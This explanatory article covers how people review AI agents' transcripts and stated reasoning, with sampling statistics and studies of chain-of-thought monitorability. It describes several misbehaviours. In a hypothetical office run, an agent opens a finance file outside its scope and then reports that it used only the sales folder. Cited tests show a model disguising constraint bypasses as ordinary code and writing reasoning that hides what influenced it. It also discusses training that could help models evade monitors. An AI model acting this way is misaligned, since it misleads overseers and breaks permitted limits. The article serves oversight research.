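# Reviewing an AI agent's stated reasoning by hand: what it can show, and how to combine it with automated checks

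## What an agent's transcript contains and what reviewers ask of it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls outside tools, such as a search engine, a command line or an email sender, reads what they return, and decides what to do next. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a transcript is the full record of a run. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers usually call this text the model's chain of thought. "Stated reasoning" is a more cautious name because it leaves open whether the text gives the model's actual reasons for its choice.

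Evaluators read stated reasoning because it seems to explain the rest of the transcript. A tool call can show that an agent opened a file, and the reasoning above the call appears to give the motive. But the reasoning may leave out or misstate whatever produced the choice. Agents also produce transcripts faster than people can read them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, collected 6,390 from one set of cybersecurity tests, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

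### One run, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its staff an office agent that can search and open files, check calendars and send email. The agent's standing instructions limit its permitted scope to opening folders of the team that gave it the task and emailing addresses inside the company. The software doesn't enforce these rules, so a tool call that breaks them can succeed. After some weeks, the company has transcripts of 6,000 runs and asks a few reviewers to look for tool calls outside the permitted scope.

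One of the 6,000 runs begins when a sales employee asks the agent to list the customers whose contracts end this quarter and email the list to a colleague. The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold or harness, gives the model the standing instructions, the request and a description of the tools. The model then writes its stated reasoning, a commentary and a tool call. The stated reasoning is a few lines about how the sales folder probably holds a contract list. The commentary is a short remark telling the employee that the agent is looking for the list. The tool call is a structured request that names a function and its inputs, here a file search in the sales folder for the word "contracts". The harness, not the model, runs the search and adds the result, called the tool output, to the record.

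The search returns a spreadsheet with customers' names but no end dates, and a note in its top row that points to a contracts file in the finance folder. In the next round of the loop, the model reads this output and reasons that the employee needs end dates, that the sheet lacks them and that finance should have them. Its next tool call opens the finance file, which is outside the agent's scope. In one more round, the agent emails the finished list. The model then makes no more tool calls and writes its final report, saying that it compiled the list from the sales folder and sent it.

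Real transcripts have the same parts, but they differ in ways a reviewer has to know about. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one model left its commentary empty in more than three quarters of its messages, and two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode although the testers had set it to "high". Runs also end in different ways. The loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool, according to the company's January 2026 post *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The institute's harness answered such a message with an automatic prompt to carry on, and a run ended only when the agent submitted the right answer or used up its context window or token allowance. A run that ends like that may contain no final report.

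Harnesses also differ in whether they return the model's earlier reasoning to it. The institute's harness returned earlier messages without the reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, requires them to send the reasoning back with each tool result, and OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, strongly recommends it. When the reasoning is sent back, a sentence the model wrote at the second step can influence its tool call at the ninth. Otherwise, the model can base later calls only on the instructions, the commentary, the tool calls and their outputs.

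### Which text is the "final reasoning"

An agent's "final reasoning" may mean the reasoning just before an action, the reasoning at the end of the run, or the final report. The finance run contains all three. Before opening the finance file, the model wrote that the dates were missing and that finance should have them. At the end of the run, after the email was sent, it reasoned about what to tell the employee and then wrote the final report.

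Of these texts, only the reasoning before the call existed when the agent made the call, so only that reasoning can have contributed to it. The model writes the reasoning at the end of the run in retrospect, when it already has the dates and the confirmation of the email. The final report, which addresses the employee, is even further removed from the call. In the invented run it omits the finance folder, so a reviewer who read only the report would pass the run as clean.

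Software can misclassify these texts. OpenAI lets developers label a message as "commentary" or "final_answer", and warns that without the label, a workflow can treat an opening remark as the final answer.

Each text also comes in more than one version. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation for users. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the hedges and reversals in the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper supports these claims by argument; its experiments cover only activations and raw reasoning.

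Customers of many commercial models can get only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and many Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates for the user between tool calls. A developer who asks for summaries receives these updates in the same form as the reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart, so a reviewer can easily mistake an update for reasoning. As of June 2026, OpenAI also withheld the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. It supplied summaries on request, along with a count of the reasoning tokens, which shows how much text the summary replaces. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, do provide the raw text, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

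Outside evaluators sometimes see more of a model's reasoning than customers do. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a pilot risk assessment in which developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. Whatever access reviewers have, their notes should record which text they reviewed and which version of it.

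### Four questions and the evidence for each

The reviewers at the invented company can ask four things about the finance file, and the transcript does not serve them equally well.

| Question | Evidence it needs | In the finance run |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls, tool outputs, and the state of the systems afterwards | The tool output and the folder's access log |
| What did it say? | Stated reasoning, commentary and final report | The reasoning names the finance folder; the report omits it |
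| Why did it do it? | A comparison in which one factor changes and the rest stays the same | Reruns with and without the note in the spreadsheet |
| How often does this happen? | A count over all runs, or over a random sample | The share of the 6,000 runs with a call outside scope |

Even the simplest of these questions, what the agent did, can't be answered from the agent's own words alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A tool call isn't enough either, because it is a request and can fail. With the tool outputs and the access log, a reader of this single run can establish that the agent opened a finance file and then reported that it had used the sales folder. That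 mismatch is a finding even if the reader can't explain why the agent did either thing.

Why the agent acted is harder to establish, because the answer is a claim about a run that never took place. If the note in the spreadsheet made the agent open the finance file, then without the note it would have left the file alone or opened it less often. The transcript holds only the run with the note. In its stated reasoning, the agent cites the missing dates as its reason for opening the file and does not mention the note. This proves little either way, because the agent may have followed the note without saying so, or it may have been going to open the file anyway.

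The direct test is a counterfactual rerun, in which the reviewer restarts the agent from the same point with the note deleted and checks whether the choice changes. Model outputs vary between runs, so one rerun can mislead, and the reviewer needs several with the note and several without it. If the agent opens the finance file in 18 of 20 reruns with the note and in 5 of 20 without it, the note made a difference. If the counts are 18 and 17, the reviewer should look for another cause, perhaps the missing dates or a scope rule buried deep in long instructions. Researchers make the same comparison in hint experiments, where they plant a suggested answer in a question and check whether the model's answer changes.

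One transcript can show that the agent may leave its scope, but not how often it does. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading transcripts by hand early on, but holds that this cannot establish rigorous evidence without systematic statistics across transcripts. In the cybersecurity tests, staff at the UK AI Security Institute read a sample of failed runs and noticed that one model kept refusing its tasks. They then looked at the lengths of all the transcripts to see how common this was. About 30% of that model's runs were some 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those runs were variants of the same refusal. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never attempted. Counting how often the agent leaves its scope across 6,000 office runs requires scanners,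 which are automated checks that go through every transcript, and any mistakes they make will affect the estimate.

A rate also needs to be reported with the set of runs it covers. The agent might open a file outside its scope in 1% of all runs, but in most of the runs where a spreadsheet points to another team's folder. Both figures could be right, and they would call for different remedies.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

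How far stated reasoning helps with these questions depends on its faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning reflects the factors that produced the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends partly on the reader. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable only for a given class of monitors, and only if the monitor beats a simple baseline on unseen cases.

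The finance run shows how faithfulness differs from usefulness to a monitor. If reruns prove that the note in the spreadsheet sent the agent to the finance file, the stated reasoning was unfaithful on that point, because it left the note out. It did name the finance folder, however, so a reader watching for calls outside scope would have caught this one from the reasoning alone. If the model had instead written that it was following the note to a folder with the code FC-07, its reasoning would have been faithful, but a reader who did not know that FC-07 belongs to finance would have missed the breach. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) allows for the first case, in which reasoning is useful evidence for a monitor although it does not faithfully explain the choice.

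Li and colleagues report a case in which the monitor was the weakest part of the review. They had open-weight models analyse code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the open-weight models, the jury's verdict matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. An independent human expert with the same material agreed moderately with the original human labels, so the material gave some basis for a judgement. The evidence that the reasoning was faithful is weaker. When the researchers suppressed a pattern in the activations associated with spotting a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They claim only that this result bears on faithfulness.

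Nobody can observe directly whether a text matches a computation, so researchers often measure faithfulness through behaviour. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ask whether the reasoning on one question helps a second model to predict the first model's answers to related questions. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the second model's accuracy without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ its accuracy with it, the score is

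$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

that is, the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning delivers. A rise from 60% to 72% gives 12 points out of a possible 40, or 0.3.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small open-weight models to reason in fewer words, and this score fell in 11 of 15 settings. In one of them, the reasoning became about 70% shorter and the score dropped from 38% to around 21%. Monitorability was less affected. A monitor that read only the reasoning could still mostly detect when a planted influence had changed an answer, except after very heavy shortening. Most of the loss in faithfulness came from answers becoming less consistent from one sample to the next, and even an honest explanation doesn't let a reader predict an inconsistent model. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is concealing anything.

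Results from one model also may not hold for the next. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that the reasoning of its new GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

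## How much people can read, and what a sample of runs can show

A person reading at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for plain prose, takes about 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word transcript. If each of the 6,390 transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests were that long, one person would need about 4,400 hours to read them all, or almost two and a half years of 35-hour weeks. This is only an illustration, since the transcripts varied in length and people read decompiled code and error messages more slowly than plain prose.

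The reviewers at the invented company have much the same problem with their 6,000 office runs. They might be able to read a few hundred, so they have to decide which ones to read and what they can conclude from them about the rest.

### Why scanners don't remove the need for readers

Scanners can go through every transcript, but people still have to read a lot, both to review what the scanners flag and to find out whether the scanners are right.

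Reading the flagged runs alone can take up all the reviewers' time. If a scanner flags 5% of the company's 6,000 runs, the reviewers have 300 transcripts to read, which takes over 200 hours at the pace above. Reviewers also need to know the subject. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agent handles new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a human reviewer has to determine whether the agent made a defensible judgement call or a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the situation with cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones.

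The need to check the scanner itself is easier to overlook. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for analysing very long runs and tries it on one in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project and wrote a paper about it. A language model sorted each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of research activity five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. This agreement measures how repeatable the labels are, not whether they are correct, because a model can consistently misapply a category.

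In the same run, the scanner labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed hardly any hypotheses, or the scanner may have missed them because it had to give each output a single main label. Pilditch and colleagues leave both explanations open, and say that measuring the scanner's errors would require independently collected human labels or some other outside reference. So a person who knows what a research hypothesis looks like has to read at least some of those outputs.

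The number of such people doesn't grow with the number of transcripts. Pilditch and colleagues call this the "human attention bottleneck", and point out that a reviewer of a long run also has to connect events far apart in it. The research run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to other agents. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, one person would need well over 600 hours to read it all.

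### What the UK AI Security Institute found in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's study is a good example of how much a small amount of reading can show when it is followed by counts over all the transcripts. The institute ran nine models on 71 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The models came from two unnamed developers and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Every task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The tasks ranged from novice to expert level, and the agent could submit unlimited guesses at the flag.

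Such a test usually produces a pass rate, which here is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The staff wanted to know whether faults in the tests had distorted these figures, and what the models had been doing.

They began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten of the 71 tasks. Two models, labelled B4 and B5, refused to do some of the work or ran into their developer's policy warnings. Three others tried and then gave up, claiming the task was impossible, asking the user for help, or writing instructions for the user to follow. The readers also noticed that models failed in different ways. For example, one kept switching between approaches, while another got stuck repeating the same tool calls.

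The staff then counted tool calls and searched the transcripts for keywords. B4, whose transcript lengths had revealed refusals in at least 30% of its attempts, called the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt, mostly to submit a refusal. A keyword search found a standard refusal sentence in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's. For three older models, fewer than three quarters of the messages contained a tool call, although a model that followed the institute's instructions would have made one in nearly every message.

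People also had to read the transcripts to interpret the counts. Someone who saw only a chart of transcript lengths could mistake an 800-message run for persistence.

The institute also had a language model scan messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task can't be solved. It ran these scanners on only a small part of the data. Scanning ten failed runs from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would probably have been lower, because failed runs tend to be the longest. That is cheap compared with paying people for 4,400 hours of reading. The staff checked the scanners against human judgement only by looking over some of the positive and negative results, and they wrote that a statistical validation would have been better.

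They also criticised their own reading, saying that a tighter protocol would have made readers record whether each feature was present or absent in each transcript. Without that record, a note that one model kept changing its approach doesn't show whether the other transcripts lacked this behaviour or the reader just didn't write it down. The protocol would also have standardised notes on frequency, across transcripts and within each one, and specified a sampling method that put statistical limits on how common a feature was in the full set.

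They also complained that nobody had defined an "issue". It could mean anything that affects the claims one can make about a model's capability, or only a failure that would go away with slightly more effort to get the model to perform. A reader using the narrower definition will record fewer issues in the same transcript.

The staff were also limited by reading only failed runs. They could learn why a model had failed when it might have succeeded, but not whether a model had passed by an unintended shortcut. They partly checked for shortcuts by counting the model's messages in each transcript. Every transcript had at least two, so there was no sign of a model guessing the flag at once or of grading that passed everything.

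### Choosing the runs

Dubois and colleagues say that reviewers can choose transcripts at random or strategically, and they list many strategies. The choice determines what reviewers can claim.

| How reviewers choose runs | What it is good for | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all runs | Estimating how common a behaviour is | A rate for the whole set, or an upper limit if no case turns up |
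| At random within groups, such as models or task types | Making sure small groups get read | A rate for each group, and one for the whole set after weighting |
| By score: passes, failures, borderline cases | Learning whether the score reflects what the agent did | That a problem exists; a rate within a score group if the draw there is random |
| By length | Finding behaviour that appears only in very long or very short runs | The same, within a band of lengths |
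| By error: failed tool calls, runs that hit a limit | Finding faults in the tools or the task | That the fault exists, and a minimum number of affected runs |
| Suspiciously short successes | Finding shortcuts and broken grading | That the shortcut exists, and a minimum number of runs that used it |

A random sample is the simplest to defend. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products on a user's behalf, used one. A researcher first read some runs without a coding scheme, then applied a fixed set of codes to 200 runs that the team had drawn uniformly at random from its main evaluation. Such a sample supports statements about the evaluation as a whole, but is much weaker evidence about any part of it. The 200 runs covered five model families, or about 40 runs per family if the shares were equal. If one family showed a behaviour in 5% of its runs, there would be about a 13% chance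 that none of its 40 sampled runs included it.

Drawing from groups deals with this, at the price of some arithmetic. Suppose 600 of the company's 6,000 runs contain a failed tool call, and the reviewers suspect that an agent that gets blocked is more likely to go looking in another team's folders. They read 150 of these runs and 150 of the other 5,400, both at random, and find 30 runs with a call outside scope in the first group and 3 in the second. Pooling the two gives 33 out of 300, or 11%, which is badly wrong for the whole set because runs with errors make up half the sample but a tenth of the population. The group rates are 20% and 2%. Weighted by group size, they come to

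$$0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 3.8\%$$

or about 228 runs instead of 660. In this example the weighted figure is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 300. The reviewers also get to read 150 runs with errors, where a simple random sample would have given them about 30.

When no such weighting is available, the honest course is to report no rate. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which turns telemetry logs into tests for agents, had people review 87 of 1,125 runs. The team took all 14 runs that its automatic grader had left unverified, then grouped the rest by model, outcome and several other features and took one run from each group. This sample covers every kind of run, but a run from a large group stands for many more runs than one from a small group, and a single run can't show how much its group varies. The paper states that none of its proportions are estimates for the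 population.

Targeted samples find problems faster than random ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at, among others, successes in very few steps, runs that stopped near a message limit, tasks on which the same agent's score varied a lot between attempts, and cases in which an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. If the company's reviewers pick out 40 suspicious runs and find 12 with a call outside scope, they can't report a rate of 30%, because they picked those runs for looking bad. They can say that the agent left its scope in at least 12 of the 6,000 runs, or 0.2%. That may be enough if the behaviour should never happen. If a targeted search finds nothing, they can't conclude that the remaining runs are clean.

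Reviewers can also cover more runs in the same time by reading less of each one. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This works for some questions but not others. In the finance run, the out-of-scope call came in the middle, so a reviewer who read only the start and end would have recorded the run as clean.

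### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the reviewers read 300 random runs and find no call outside scope. The true rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If the agent leaves its scope in a proportion $p$ of its runs, the probability that one random run is clean is $1-p$, and the probability that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

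$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 runs the limit is about 1%, or some 60 of the company's 6,000 runs, so there could be dozens of breaches among the runs nobody read even though the 300 were clean.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it in 1983. It has long been used in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and said it was valid for samples of more than 30. Replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives 99% confidence and raises the limit for 300 runs to about 1.5%.

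The same formula gives the number of runs reviewers need to read to see a rare behaviour at all. If a behaviour occurs in 1 run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 10,000 words per run, that is about 2,100 hours of reading. With 300 runs, their chance is only 26%. Reading a random sample by hand is therefore a poor way to look for rare behaviour, however careful the readers are. This is the strongest practical reason to use scanners over all the runs.

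Even when reviewers find cases, the uncertainty is large. Three cases in 300 runs give an estimated rate of 1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%. For the company, that means between 12 and about 175 breaches.

The strength of a claim also depends on which runs it covers. The rule of three assumes the sample is tiny compared with the whole, which suits a claim about how the agent will behave in future. A claim about these particular 6,000 runs can be stronger if the reviewers have read most of them. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that a count of zero means more as the sample approaches the whole population. If reviewers read 5,400 of the 6,000 runs, chosen at random, and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that at most one case was left, because a sample that size would miss both of two cases only about 1% of the time. If they read only 300, adjusting for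 the share they read would make too little difference to bother with.

These calculations assume that readers recognise every case they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who sees a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If readers notice only 80% of the calls outside scope that they see, 300 clean runs count as 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 75 runs. The 80% figure may be too low for something visible in the tool calls, but far too high for something readers have to infer from the agent's stated reasoning. If it is far too high, sample size is no longer the main source of doubt.

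### When runs repeat the same task

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but in evaluations they often aren't. The institute's agents attempted each task ten times. If something in a task tempts an agent to do what it isn't allowed to do, several of the ten attempts are likely to go wrong. Without such a temptation, all ten may be clean. Ten clean attempts at one task are therefore weaker evidence than one clean attempt at each of ten tasks.

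Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping shrinks the useful size of a sample. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula:

$$DE = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs that reviewers read per task, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. At $\rho = 0$, two attempts at one task are no more alike than attempts at two different tasks. At $\rho = 1$, every attempt at a task has the same result, so reading more than one is wasted effort. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, make the same point about identical patients at one clinic.

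Suppose the company's 6,000 runs came from ten attempts at each of 600 tasks, and the reviewers picked 30 tasks at random and read all ten attempts at each. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 0.3 \times 9 = 3.7$, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 81 independent runs. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.6%, or from 60 to about 220 of the 6,000 runs.

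Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had agents attempt questions up to 64 times each and measured how far the results depended on the question. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools, the correlation ran from 0.304 to 0.774, so the assumed 0.3 is at the low end. At 0.774, 300 runs in groups of ten would be worth only 38 independent runs, and a clean sample could not rule out a rate of up to about 7.6%. These correlations are for whether answers were right, and the correlation for leaving scope could be quite different. Littenberg and MacLean found values from almost zero to 0.288 for different facts about the same patients.

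Reviewers can't estimate how cases cluster within tasks from a sample with no cases. They can borrow a value from similar behaviour, or assume the worst case and count each task once. For 30 tasks, the worst case gives an upper limit of about 9.5%. The simple formula also relies on assumptions that may not always hold, as Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) warn in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. If the number of runs per task varies a lot, the cautious choice for $m$ is the largest number of runs in any task.

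Reviewers need the correction if they picked tasks and read every attempt. If they instead drew 300 runs at random from all 6,000, the 1% limit holds for those 6,000 runs, however alike the attempts at a task are. To say how the agent would behave on new tasks, they also need to allow for repeated tasks. Each model in the institute's data made 710 attempts, but at a correlation of 0.3, reading all of them would give only about as much information about new tasks as 192 independent attempts.

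Published results often skip this step. *evalci (2026)*, a paper on a statistics library for model evaluations, cites 2024 work by Miller in which margins of error that allowed for repeated sampling of the same question could be more than three times the usual ones. Tripling the margin is equivalent to having a ninth of the data. Reviewers can just as easily make this mistake within a single run. 300 runs with 30 tool calls each give reviewers 9,000 calls, but calls in the same run share instructions, tools and everything the agent has already read. Dividing 3 by 9,000 would therefore give a limit that is far too low.

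The cheapest remedy is to spread the reading out. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an average over $n$ tasks, with a fixed total of $B$ runs, as

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between attempts at one task. Once the budget is fixed, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. They work out that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Their example assumes that tasks differ far more than attempts do, but at a correlation of 0.3 the reduction is still about 61%. For the company's reviewers, this means reading one run from each of 300 tasks, which takes the same 200-odd hours as ten runs from each of 30 and brings the limit for a clean sample back to about 1%.

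## Checking whether the reasoning text is fit to be used as evidence

When the company's reviewers find a tool call outside the permitted scope in their 300 runs, they should check whether the reasoning text above it can support any conclusion about motives before they look for one there. They should check whether the text is the original, whether the model wrote anything before the call, whether it wrote enough for a step of that difficulty, how the developer trained the model, and whether the text mentions a test. The text may be unfaithful even if it passes all these checks, and it may still support a narrower claim if it fails.

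### Is the text the original or a summary?

If reviewers had only a summary of the reasoning in the finance run, and it didn't mention the note in the spreadsheet, they couldn't tell whether the agent or the model that wrote the summary had left the note out. Reviewers therefore shouldn't attribute an omission from a summary to the agent. They can make more use of what a summary does mention, as leads to check against the tool calls.

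If the agent used 4,000 reasoning tokens, or about 3,000 words, a 60-word summary is 2% of the original length. If the conclusion depends on the agent's motive, reviewers should ask the developer for the original reasoning. If they can't get it, they should rely on tool calls and reruns.

Even specialists don't always get full access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo couldn't see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute full reasoning but temporarily asked it to process the text only with OpenAI's own models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the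 institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Did the model write anything before the call?

Sometimes there is no reasoning to read. OpenAI found that Astra produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning and only made tool calls, according to Financial Express.

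Missing reasoning text before a tool call can also be a fault in the record. If the reasoning token count is positive but the text is missing, the harness or the developer withheld it, and the reviewers should try to get it before going on. If the count is zero, they should check whether the reasoning mode was on and look for a plan in earlier steps. If they find no plan, they should record that the agent gave no reason.

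Calls without any reasoning have to stay in the count. Suppose the reviewers find 40 calls outside scope, 12 of them without reasoning, and 20 of the other 28 cite missing data. The agent stated that reason for 50% of the calls outside scope, not 71%, which is the share among only the 28 calls with reasoning. If the agent had written something every time, the figure could have been between 50% and 80%. The 12 calls without reasoning may also differ from the rest, for example because they were easier.

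### Did it write enough for the difficulty of the step?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers, recommends monitoring models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. How fragile it is depends on why a model writes its reasoning down. The model may have to because it can't do the task otherwise (necessity), or it may merely tend to (propensity).

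Writing out reasoning is sometimes a necessity because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If a problem takes more successive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text then contains part of the work, and the model would probably fail without it. The model can do an easy step without writing anything, so whatever it does write reflects a propensity, which training can change. Steps that are too hard to do without writing therefore leave more evidence in the text than easy ones.

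Models can now do a lot more without writing out their reasoning than they could at the start of 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on short-answer questions without letting it reason first, and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which it fails half the time. This was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

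These horizon estimates are uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which were too easy to show where it starts to fail. To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. In an appendix note, they prefer to compare models by the median over the benchmarks that still gave a usable result, which is 2 to 3 minutes for Astra. Astra is no better than GPT-5.5 by that measure, but it leaves out the benchmarks Astra had mastered.

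The raw scores are more reliable. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems and Astra solved 77%. Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, with 92% compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. On Sudoku, Astra scored only 31% compared with 25%, so the kind of problem matters as well as its length.

A reviewer can ask how long a competent person would have to think about the step. Deciding to look in the finance folder takes seconds, so the agent didn't need to write anything first. Its few lines about missing dates are there because of its propensity to write out its reasoning.

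Now suppose the agent had to work out the end dates from the start dates, renewal clauses and notice periods of 80 customers. A person would need hours for this, so a correct list after three lines of reasoning would be odd. The reviewer should check whether the agent did the work elsewhere, perhaps in a script, or copied the dates from a file.

An agent may need to write out a lot of reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, but usually not to decide to ignore a rule. The need to reason in writing therefore preserves more evidence of how an agent did something than of why.

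OpenAI's own tests also show that length matters. A second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor caught with the share of clean cases that it cleared:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

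A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of clean ones scores 0.72. Scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the gap came from short reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed.

But a long text isn't always enough. In two of the test sets, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra still scored lower than Sol when their reasoning was equally long. A planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly said it was bypassing the constraint. A monitor can also do worse with more text, as happened in a UK AI Security Institute test that Exame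 describes.

But monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often. Reviewers who find the reasoning too short should therefore give more weight to the rest of the transcript.

### Did training reward how the reasoning looks?

If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it does. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that training directly against unwanted reasoning may make a model better at avoiding detection.

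Reviewers usually can't test for this, so they have to look for a statement from the developer. OpenAI writes that it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind acted on Astra's reasoning. If the developer says nothing, reviewers should record that the training is unknown and give little weight to reasoning that looks innocent. An admission of a bad motive is still worth following up, because this kind of training would have discouraged it.

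OpenAI separately measures how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, which it calls controllability. The test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. OpenAI reports results only for the question-answering tasks, and compares reasoning texts of similar length because long ones are harder to control. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

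Until recently, low scores on tests of whether models can control their reasoning text were a reason to trust that text. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of its reasoning texts at a length of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In the study behind the test, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used it, and then used it four more times. Most models scored below 10%. Press accounts differ on the highest score, which was 36.1% according to The Decoder and about 15.4% according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

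In that study, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, made reasoning harder to control. It made Astra's reasoning easier to control, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

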